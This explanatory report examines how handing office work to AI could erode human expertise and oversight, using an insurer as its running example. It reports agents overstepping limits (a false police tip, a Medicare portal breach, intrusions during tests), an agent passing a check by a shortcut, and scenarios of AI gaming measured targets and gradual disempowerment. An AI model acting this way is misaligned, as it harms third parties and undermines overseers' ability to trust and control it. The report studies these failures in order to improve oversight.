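An employer can count its outputs, so it can see a shortage of time coming. A shortage of skill takes longer to appear. Catalini and colleagues call the mechanism the "missing junior loop". Juniors learn what matters in a case by doing routine work beside experienced people, who show them which details to examine and which to ignore. If AI does the routine work, juniors lose that training, and later there are fewer people who can check AI. In the model, expertise changes at the rate

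δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σT_sim)^(1−γ) − dS,

where S is the stock of expertise, T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time spent on routine work and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. The fidelity σ, from 0 to 1, measures how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The weight γ sets how much education matters relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise is lost.

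If juniors' routine work falls to a quarter of its former level and nothing replaces it, expertise eventually falls by half when education and practice have equal weight (0.25^0.5 = 0.5). It falls by 24 per cent when education has a weight of 0.8, and by 67 per cent when education has a weight of 0.2. Catalini and colleagues think practice matters a great deal in most high-stakes work, but they don't estimate the weights for any occupation, and nobody else has measured them.

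The equation is also too strict in multiplying education by practice, which implies that someone with no practice gains no expertise, however long they study. And it leaves out learning by checking. A trainee who reviews AI's coverage decisions with an examiner, and hears why some are wrong, is practising judgement, though this may teach less than deciding the claims would. In the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, people who left more of the work to the agent understood that work less, but nobody was explaining the agent's mistakes to them.

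Gan adds the delay. In that version,

seniors next year = (1 − δ) × seniors this year + μ × juniors who started L years ago,

where δ is now the share of seniors who leave each year, μ is the share of juniors who become seniors, and L is the number of years this takes. Take an insurer with 100 senior examiners that loses 3.3 per cent of them a year and replaces them with people it hired ten years earlier. In 2022 it permanently cuts its intake of trainees by a fifth. The number of examiners doesn't change until 2032. It then drifts down towards 80, reaching about 94 in 2042 and 90 in 2053.

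The 3.3 per cent comes from an illustrative scenario of Gan's, with lags of 6, 10 and 15 years, which would put the first effects in 2028, 2032 or 2037. These dates are simply calculated from the lags and don't indicate how large the fall will be. But the delay shows why an employer would see no warning in its own staffing figures. For a decade the insurer saves the trainees' wages and has as many examiners as before. When the shortage comes, it can hire from competitors only if they kept training people.

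Hiring fewer juniors would eventually leave fewer seniors in any occupation where juniors become seniors. Gan's more distinctive prediction is that each senior will also judge less well, having spent their junior years passing on AI's drafts instead of writing their own. An insurer that keeps hiring trainees would avoid the shortage but could still end up with seniors who judge less well, and its staff list would not show this. Gan's data end in 2025, too early to test either prediction.

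### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

Researchers can now test whether fewer people are starting out. The most quoted estimate, from September 2025 data, is a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has since extended the series to June 2026, using payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. Employment at these ages fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

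The older figure of 16 per cent adjusts for what was happening at each firm and the newer figure of 19 per cent doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable. On the newer measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more, and reduced hiring is the pattern that would interrupt training.

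Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use is associated with about 10 per cent lower employment among the youngest workers, and the association weakens with age. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. The reinforcement learning index fits this explanation less well, because it places the most learnable work in mid-level jobs.

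Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they give good reasons for caution. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 to 9 per cent. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or that AI is best at what graduates learn from books. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024, about 2 percentage points compared with 13 in the payroll data. However, in professional, information and financial services, the group that includes the insurance office, the gaps in the two sources are nearly the same, at 21 and 23 points.

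A comparison of firms shows a similar pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million US workers and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. According to Gan's summary, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, again through slower hiring, while senior employment showed no break in trend. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm under pressure to cut costs might both invest in AI and hire fewer trainees for that reason.

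Other studies find no effect specific to juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. It also cites a Danish study that found AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment. Rost and Stephany cite data from 110 economies in which advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors. These results weaken the claim that AI replaces juniors in particular. Training is still a concern, because an occupation that advertises fewer posts at every level takes on fewer beginners.

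### Two results that seem to contradict the fall

Gan looked for an effect on young workers in a US household survey and found none. The test compared people aged 22 to 30 with people aged 35 to 64 in white-collar occupations, to check whether the young had become less likely to be in work after 2022 if their occupation involved more execution. The data were good enough to rule out an effect of about 0.8 percentage points or more. But the survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, and a graduate who never gets a first job in claims and works in a café instead is not in the sample. The two findings are compatible, because the change in the payroll data is in hiring, which this test doesn't measure.

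Employment in white-collar occupations that involve more execution has grown more slowly in every period since 2012. Occupations with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had employment growth that was slower by about 0.9 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2016, 1.4 from 2016 to 2019, 1.0 from 2019 to 2022 and 1.4 from 2022 to 2025. There is no visible break after the release of ChatGPT, so whatever holds back execution-heavy occupations began long before it. Most of the pattern reflects differences between broad groups, such as office support and management.

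That is a strong objection to attributing the whole pattern to AI. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because the test covers workers of all ages and could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the pattern itself. Also, when Gan ranked occupations by the older Eloundou exposure score instead of by execution, the more exposed occupations fell behind faster after 2022 than during the pandemic, though not significantly faster than in 2016 to 2019.

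### Did remote work do it?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer a different explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The jobs people can do with AI are mostly jobs they can do from home, and the two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. Using data on 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, they found that a two-standard-deviation increase in either kind of exposure, taken alone, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

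The timing gives them some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute this. In their payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations only from 18 to 15 per cent. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the data. Young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 points on others early in the pandemic, lost that lead by late 2022, and have since lost another 17 points. If the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in 2022. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, and AI, which kept improving, explains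 that somewhat more easily than a move to remote work that began in 2020, although employers may have been slow to change how they hire.

The evidence that fewer young people are entering exposed desk jobs in the United States is stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Such a fall would reduce the later supply of checkers whatever its cause, because someone who wasn't hired as a trainee in 2024 can't be a senior examiner in 2034. But the remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, an insurer could bring trainees and examiners into the same office, but that won't replace the work trainees used to learn from if AI has taken it over.

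### Losing a skill by not using it

Experienced people may also lose their skills, which would reduce the number of capable checkers without a ten-year delay. Losing a skill differs from inattention because an inattentive examiner could still find the error by looking harder.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at several centres. After the centres introduced AI that helps to spot growths, the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Taken at face value, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

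Critics have serious objections to the study. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though they probably would have if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial of the same class of AI found no improvement in detection while doctors were using it, which makes it less obvious that they would come to depend on it.

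Research on pilots gives more support to the concern about loss of skill. Automation left their manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which are the skills a checker needs. Calculators are the main counterexample. Reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that they improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a clerk who receives a finished coverage decision may have nothing left to decide. Employers can reasonably test for loss of skill, but the colonoscopy figures are too uncertain to estimate how large it will be.

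### Practice without real work

Catalini and colleagues mainly propose simulated practice to make up for the missing junior loop. In their equation, an hour of simulation replaces σ hours of real work, where σ is the simulation's fidelity. If routine work falls from 40 hours a week to 10, a perfect simulation fills the gap in 30 hours, and one with a fidelity of 0.5 needs 60. Simulation could also teach some things better than ordinary work. A trainee might see a misread exclusion once in two weeks on the job, but ten times in a morning of practice, with an explanation each time.

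Someone has to pay for simulator training. A junior clerk who drafts letters is useful while learning, but a trainee in a simulator produces nothing the insurer can sell. At clerks' median wage, four hours of practice a week would cost about $4,700 a year for each trainee, not counting the simulator or an examiner's time. The trainee may take the skill to a competitor, so each insurer has a reason to let others do the training.

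Making the simulation realistic is the harder problem. A good simulator needs realistic cases, a way to score answers, and quick feedback, but developers can use the same things to train AI to do the task. Simulated practice will therefore be easiest to build where people are needed least, and hardest for tasks such as negotiation, where a simulated claimant has no money at stake. Catalini and colleagues particularly want simulation for work that is hardest to measure, but their argument is theoretical, and they report no trial in which people trained this way became better at checking AI.

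They also describe a process that could reduce the need for checkers. An expert's corrections to AI can become training data, which makes AI better at the cases the expert used to handle. They call this the "codifier's curse", because experts help to automate their own work. This would partly help the insurer, since AI that has learned from thousands of corrections needs fewer of them. But the remaining cases would be the unfamiliar ones, which require the most experience, and examiners would have had less routine work to learn from.

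An insurer can train people with its closed claim files, including some that went to appeal or to court, without waiting for a sophisticated simulator. Trainees could decide these claims from the original documents without AI, then compare their decisions with the outcomes and discuss the differences with an examiner. Experienced examiners could do the same a few times a year to see whether their unaided judgement was slipping. But where a wrong decision was never challenged, the file records it as the outcome, so a trainee who decided the claim correctly would appear to be wrong.

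## Finding the points where oversight fails

An insurer with plenty of good examiners still has to decide where they should look, and the order in which it handed tasks to AI can help. The tasks handed over first tend to involve high volumes and linked steps, and people often check only the finished product. That leaves five places to search: steps inside a chain that no one reads, side effects outside the output, rare errors in large routine streams, decisions whose results come back late, and tasks people trust AI with because they trusted it with an easier one. All five have documented cases, though several come from AI companies' own tests, which may not resemble ordinary office work.

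Putting a person in charge of an agent doesn't close these gaps by itself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that someone who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach that goal. To supervise the agent, the person needs to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in before a mistake spreads. Developers tend to provide ways to step in, such as a pause button, but not the information a person needs to decide when to use them.

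### Steps that no one reads

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

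The lab knew the right answer in advance, which most offices don't, but comparing the output with it still didn't expose the fault. An insurer could have the same problem if it asked an agent to estimate the average cost of a burst pipe from 40 closed claims. If the agent used one typical claim instead of averaging all 40, its estimate might be right to within a few dollars this month and wrong by thousands the next.

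Early delegation makes such faults more likely because employers have reason to hand over neighbouring steps together and check only the last, as in the task chains that Demirer and colleagues modelled. Reading every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

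An easier test is to change an input that should affect the result. If the agent's estimate stays the same after someone removes 39 of the 40 claims, the agent probably wasn't using them. An examiner can likewise add an exclusion to a copy of a policy and see whether the AI's decision changes.

Some faults do not change even the summary figures. The lab's lead researcher worried about agents that pass data between two programming languages, one numbering rows from 0 and the other from 1. Every label can then shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. In an insurer's payment file, a one-row shift could send each claimant the next claimant's money without changing the total. Tracing one known claim from the original form to the payment would reveal the fault in a minute or two.

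People can also pass work along a chain without anyone checking it. In a Delaware federal case, a court discovered that a brief cited legal authorities that AI had invented, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. A manager can check an office's records for a similar warning sign, which is that people regularly approve documents too soon after receiving them to have checked them.

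### Side effects outside the output

Reviewing an agent's output doesn't show what else the agent did while producing it. That leaves a gap in the oversight of web research and form-filling, which employers have good reason to hand over early because someone can often check the results quickly. Employers also seldom needed to tell human researchers not to invent evidence on other people's websites, so they may never have written that rule down.

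On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. Claude used it to submit a false tip, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but, according to Anthropic's report, "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

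Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a record of the submission from the start but didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police also had a copy, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that they learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

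Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but in large part because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a real murder case.

An agent doing a research task shouldn't need to send anything, so anything it sends is a warning sign. Software could count the forms each agent submits, the messages it sends and the records it changes. If the expected number is zero, someone should look into even one such action on the same day. Counting doesn't work for an agent that writes to policyholders all day, so the employer would need to compare each of its messages with a list of people it may contact.

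In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

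| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

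OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the office of Australia's prime minister. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Closer monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened only the first of these three delays. Part of the last delay occurred because OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. An employer reviewing its own incidents should time discovery and reporting separately, because different people have to fix the delays in each.

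A company also cannot rely on the affected organisation to raise the alarm. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. CyberScoop reported that two of the three had not detected this before Anthropic contacted them.

All of these actions took place inside AI companies' own operations, and the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so we can't tell from them how often an agent in a claims office would do something similar. They do show that a complete record of an agent's actions can go unread for weeks.

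### Rare errors in a large stream

High-volume tasks are attractive to hand to AI because the savings on each item soon cover the setup cost. The volume also makes rare errors harder to spot. Suppose AI writes 10,000 letters a month and makes a serious error in one of every 2,000, or five a month. A supervisor who reads 200 letters a month at random would find an error about once in ten months. Finding no errors in those 200 letters is only mildly reassuring, because even if 1.5 per cent of all letters were wrong, or 150 a month, about one sample in 20 would contain no errors.

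Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale when it looked for cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases. It missed a set of records that Anthropic found in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Those records contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

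People could not have reviewed these records by hand. At one minute per record, reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 years of full-time work, and reading only the flagged ones would take 77 years. Claude may have the same blind spots when reviewing its actions as it had when taking them, but the realistic alternative was to leave most of the records unread.

A search can also miss problems that the searchers aren't looking for. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and found the false police tip 19 days later. The September search was for intrusions, and Anthropic considers the tip much less serious. An insurer that searches its letters for wrong amounts may find them all and still miss a letter that reveals a policyholder's illness to a neighbour.

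Rare errors often have a common cause, which makes them easier to find. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. An employer can group the items in a stream by source, type of form and software version, then check a few from each group. If a new version of one form causes all five bad letters each month, and only 50 letters use that form, checking ten of them would find at least one error about two times in three, while checking ten letters from the whole stream would almost certainly find none.

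### Results that come back late

An employer's first trial of AI can look successful when mistakes in the task take a long time to surface. Suppose an insurer lets AI refuse claims in a three-month trial, and a wrong refusal usually takes nine months to come to light. At the end of the trial, the manager sees no errors and may extend the arrangement. A more useful figure is the number of decisions that are at least nine months old, which here is zero. Without that figure in the trial report, the manager can't tell whether the AI made no errors or its errors haven't surfaced yet.

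Health insurance provides an older example. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the ProPublica journalists Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that the US insurer Cigna used software to flag claims in which a test didn't match the listed diagnosis. Company doctors then signed refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna said the software matched codes and was not AI, and that it helped to pay doctors faster.

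Feedback was scarce as well as slow. According to the journalists, Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Suppose 10 per cent of 300,000 refusals were wrong, and patients were equally likely to appeal whether or not the refusal was wrong. Patients would file 15,000 appeals, of which 1,500 should succeed. An insurer that divided successful appeals by all refusals would calculate an error rate of 0.5 per cent, while dividing by the number of appeals would give the correct 10 per cent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so dividing by appeals may overstate the error rate, but it is still a better warning sign.

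Patients sued after the report appeared, and in 2024 California passed a law that requires a licensed clinician to make decisions about medical necessity. Such a requirement would not have prevented what the journalists described, because doctors had signed the refusals. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system's failures without much power to prevent them. The term may excuse Cigna's doctors too readily, since they could have asked to read more of the files, but the process allowed 1.2 seconds per case, which is too little time to read a file.

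### Trust carried over from another task

People who have watched AI do one task well may assume it will do the next one equally well. The first tasks handed to AI encourage this assumption because they are often the ones it does best. An insurance clerk who has approved 500 good AI-written letters may review the AI's coverage checks just as quickly, although the letters are little evidence of how well it reads policy exclusions.

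In court filings, this can go wrong when a lawyer who reasonably trusts AI to improve the wording of a brief also trusts it to find the cases the brief cites. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools gave made-up or false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. Newer tools may do better. Suppose a lawyer expects the 1 per cent error rate they have seen in AI-written emails, but the research tool's rate is 17 per cent. Over ten independent answers, they would expect about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false result, when the actual chance is about 84 per cent.

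Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers have kept filing such briefs despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Many lawyers must know by now that AI can invent cases, so misplaced trust may not be the main reason. Some may skip the check because they are short of time and expect to get away with it, much like the worker in Huang and colleagues' model. More warnings would do little to make those lawyers check.

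An employer can distinguish trust carried over from an earlier task from a general lack of time by looking at how long people spend on each check. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar task should start slowly and speed up with practice. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on the first coverage check, the same as on the five-hundredth letter, has probably brought a habit from the earlier task. If checks of every kind get shorter in a busy week, time pressure is the more likely cause.

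### What the known cases leave out

Someone detected every case described here, and then disclosed or reported it. Invented citations are unusually easy to detect because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and either side or the judge can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. Few internal reports have such motivated readers, so the courts may have more known AI errors than other workplaces because they are better at catching them.

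The number of known cases has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, about three times as many (Vaquill, 2026). But Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only cases a court has addressed, not all fake citations or all uses of AI in filings. If three times as many lawyers were using AI, the error rate might not have changed, and courts may also have become quicker to notice invented material.

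Company disclosures are also limited because the company decides what to look for and what to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not discover or disclose two of the latest cases, which it rated critical, until months after they happened. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

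The number of incidents a company reports is a poor basis for ranking it, because a company that never searches its records will have few to disclose. The incident rate also depends on which records are counted. Anthropic's three original cases in 141,000 security tests give a rate of about one in 47,000, while its four cases in 481 million records of all kinds give a rate of about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so much work in which Claude had little opportunity to enter anyone's system. For an insurer, the useful denominator is the number of times AI could have made the error.

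An employer can also estimate how many errors its reviewers have missed. Suppose two examiners separately review the same 500 letters. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second examiner caught 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second examiner catches about half of all errors. If 15 is about half, there are about 30 in total. Together the examiners found 25 different errors, so they probably missed about five. This method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the two examiners don't tend to miss the same ones. If both overlook the same misleading phrase, the true number of errors is higher than the estimate.

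### Can sensible handovers add up to lost influence?

An insurer could fix all five weak points in its own office and still contribute to a larger problem. Some AI safety researchers argue that many separate handovers, each reasonable on its own, could leave people with little influence over how society runs. They suggest two main ways this might happen.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one point where oversight could fail in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). A goal is easier to pursue when progress is easy to measure, because people can try many approaches and keep whatever raises the score. Machine learning widens that advantage by trying far more approaches than people could. Society would therefore become much better at reducing reported crime, for example, but not necessarily at preventing crime. Progress on the measured goal would at first bring progress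 on the real one, but the two would later diverge. People would find this increasingly hard to notice or correct, because AI would also be shaping the information they relied on. The essay also discusses AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on them.

This could happen on a small scale in a claims office that judges its AI by how quickly it closes claims, how much it pays out and how few policyholders complain. The AI could improve all three figures by paying people who are likely to complain and refusing people who aren't. The office would get worse at paying valid claims while its monthly report looked excellent. A manager who noticed could start auditing a random sample of refusals. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while, so the disagreement is about whether people can keep finding new measures as quickly as AI makes the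 old ones unreliable.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that people already deal with agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and fund managers. He argued that economists' decades of research on these relationships give no reason to expect a disaster simply because the agent becomes more capable. Carlier and Davidson reviewed that research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that it gives limited guidance either way, partly because its models rarely deal with agents far more capable than the people they serve. Hanson's comparison also depends on people being able to get outside help. Someone with a dishonest lawyer can hire another lawyer to uncover the dishonesty, but a second opinion is less useful if every available adviser is an AI with the same blind spots.

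*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes the other route, which doesn't require AI to pursue the wrong goal. Companies and governments pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, institutions lose a reason to respond to the people who used to do it. Competition makes it hard for any one company to hold back, because a rival that delegates more can charge less. People also lose influence outside work, since workers with less income have less weight as consumers and donors, and companies that have gained power can use it to shape politics and culture. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* notes that the paper presents a scenario and gives no probability or timetable.

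One objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet governments court their votes. Influence therefore depends less on labour than a simple version of the argument implies. But today's pensioners live alongside workers whom the state can't do without, so their example doesn't show that voting rights would keep their force if hardly anyone's work were needed.

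Critics also point out that AI systems which do what their users want could warn people that they are losing influence and help them resist it. Kulveit replied to such objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), arguing that many people solve the problem in one part of society by assuming that another part will stay healthy. For example, they expect the state to protect workers from economic change, but when asked what keeps the state responsive, they point to citizens' economic power. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on that circular reasoning, but it doesn't prove that every safeguard would fail at once. Voters could act while they still had plenty of influence, and a warning from a trusted AI adviser might help them do so.

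Present-day evidence is too limited to settle the matter. EconoTimes also reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies, published in April 2026. Where those companies had introduced AI, workers spent less time operating processes by hand and more time supervising automated systems. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument could see this as the first stage, while critics could reply that supervisors have more authority than operators. Which reading is right depends on what the supervisors can do, because people can hold a supervisory role, as Cigna's doctors did, without exercising much control.

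Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, of major company decisions and of lawmaking, but they don't say at what level any of these shares should prompt action. They also discuss requiring human oversight, limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, and taxing the revenue it generates, while accepting that companies may evade such rules and that society would give up some benefits.

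AI's share of decisions is an imperfect measure of how much influence people have lost, since a person can approve every decision and change none. An insurer could learn more about its own situation by counting how often reviewers overturn AI's decisions when they have time to read the file, and how often those changes stand. It could also ask how long its staff would need to take a task back. If they could return to checking coverage by hand within a week, the insurer can still reverse the handover, but it can lose that option without ever deciding to if nobody there remembers how to do the checks.

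## Deciding where to put limited human checking

An insurer will usually have far more AI outputs than its staff have time to check, and the law does little to determine which ones they check. European rules require human oversight for some uses of AI, but they exempt several simple tasks that employers tend to hand over early, and they barely apply to claims offices. The insurer can spend its checking time where it prevents the largest expected loss, but keep some for random samples in case its estimates are wrong.

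### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Companies that develop such systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to notice automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, an employer using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

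None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers had planned to start with Annex III in August 2026 but postponed it in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

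Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum number of outputs to check or a share of errors that the checks must catch. Its closest equivalent is a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities.

It is also unclear how to test whether an employer complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but to learn whether reviewers would notice a reason to press it, someone has to plant errors and count how many they catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes the law for concentrating on providers and doing too little about design and context,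 which also cause automation bias. A provider can warn an examiner not to trust AI too much, but the employer decides how much time the examiner has for each claim.

### Do the exemptions cover the tasks handed over first?

A system used for one of the purposes in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four ways to qualify: the system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, look for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their health or reliability, never qualifies.

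These descriptions fit some of the work that employers hand over early. Suppose a life insurer uses AI to help decide whom to cover, a high-risk use. Turning a written application into database entries would probably count as a narrow procedural task under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Tidying a letter that an underwriter has drafted would count as improving finished work. Writing the letter from scratch would not, though a letter that only reports a decision may not influence that decision.

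File summaries are harder to classify. Under the draft, a system that labels material "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, and leaving something out of a summary involves a similar judgement. An insurer that treated summaries as mere preparation would exempt the clerical task that people watched least and that takes longest to check. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case can't count as preparatory.

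The exemptions therefore only partly overlap with the tasks handed over first. They depend on how much a task influences a decision, not on how easily someone can check it. Influence is a sensible guide to stakes, but a task that involves no judgement can still affect the outcome. For example, a date of birth copied wrongly changes a life insurance premium just as a bad judgement would.

A task can also lose its exemption when an agent links it to others. If one agent copies the application, summarises the medical file and recommends a premium, the whole chain counts as a single high-risk system under the draft, even if copying alone would be exempt. This rule deals well with task chains in which people check only the last step. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by adding a human reviewer.

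Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, which tempts them to decide that they do. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July 2026 amendments kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must supply.

The exemptions hardly matter for the insurer with the burst pipe, because Annex III doesn't cover home insurance. The draft guidelines also place health insurance claims management outside the high-risk category, even though they say the outcome may affect what policyholders receive. Unless the final version differs, an insurer in the EU could use AI to assess health claims with no duty under Article 14 to have a person oversee it.

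### Why a human signature is not enough

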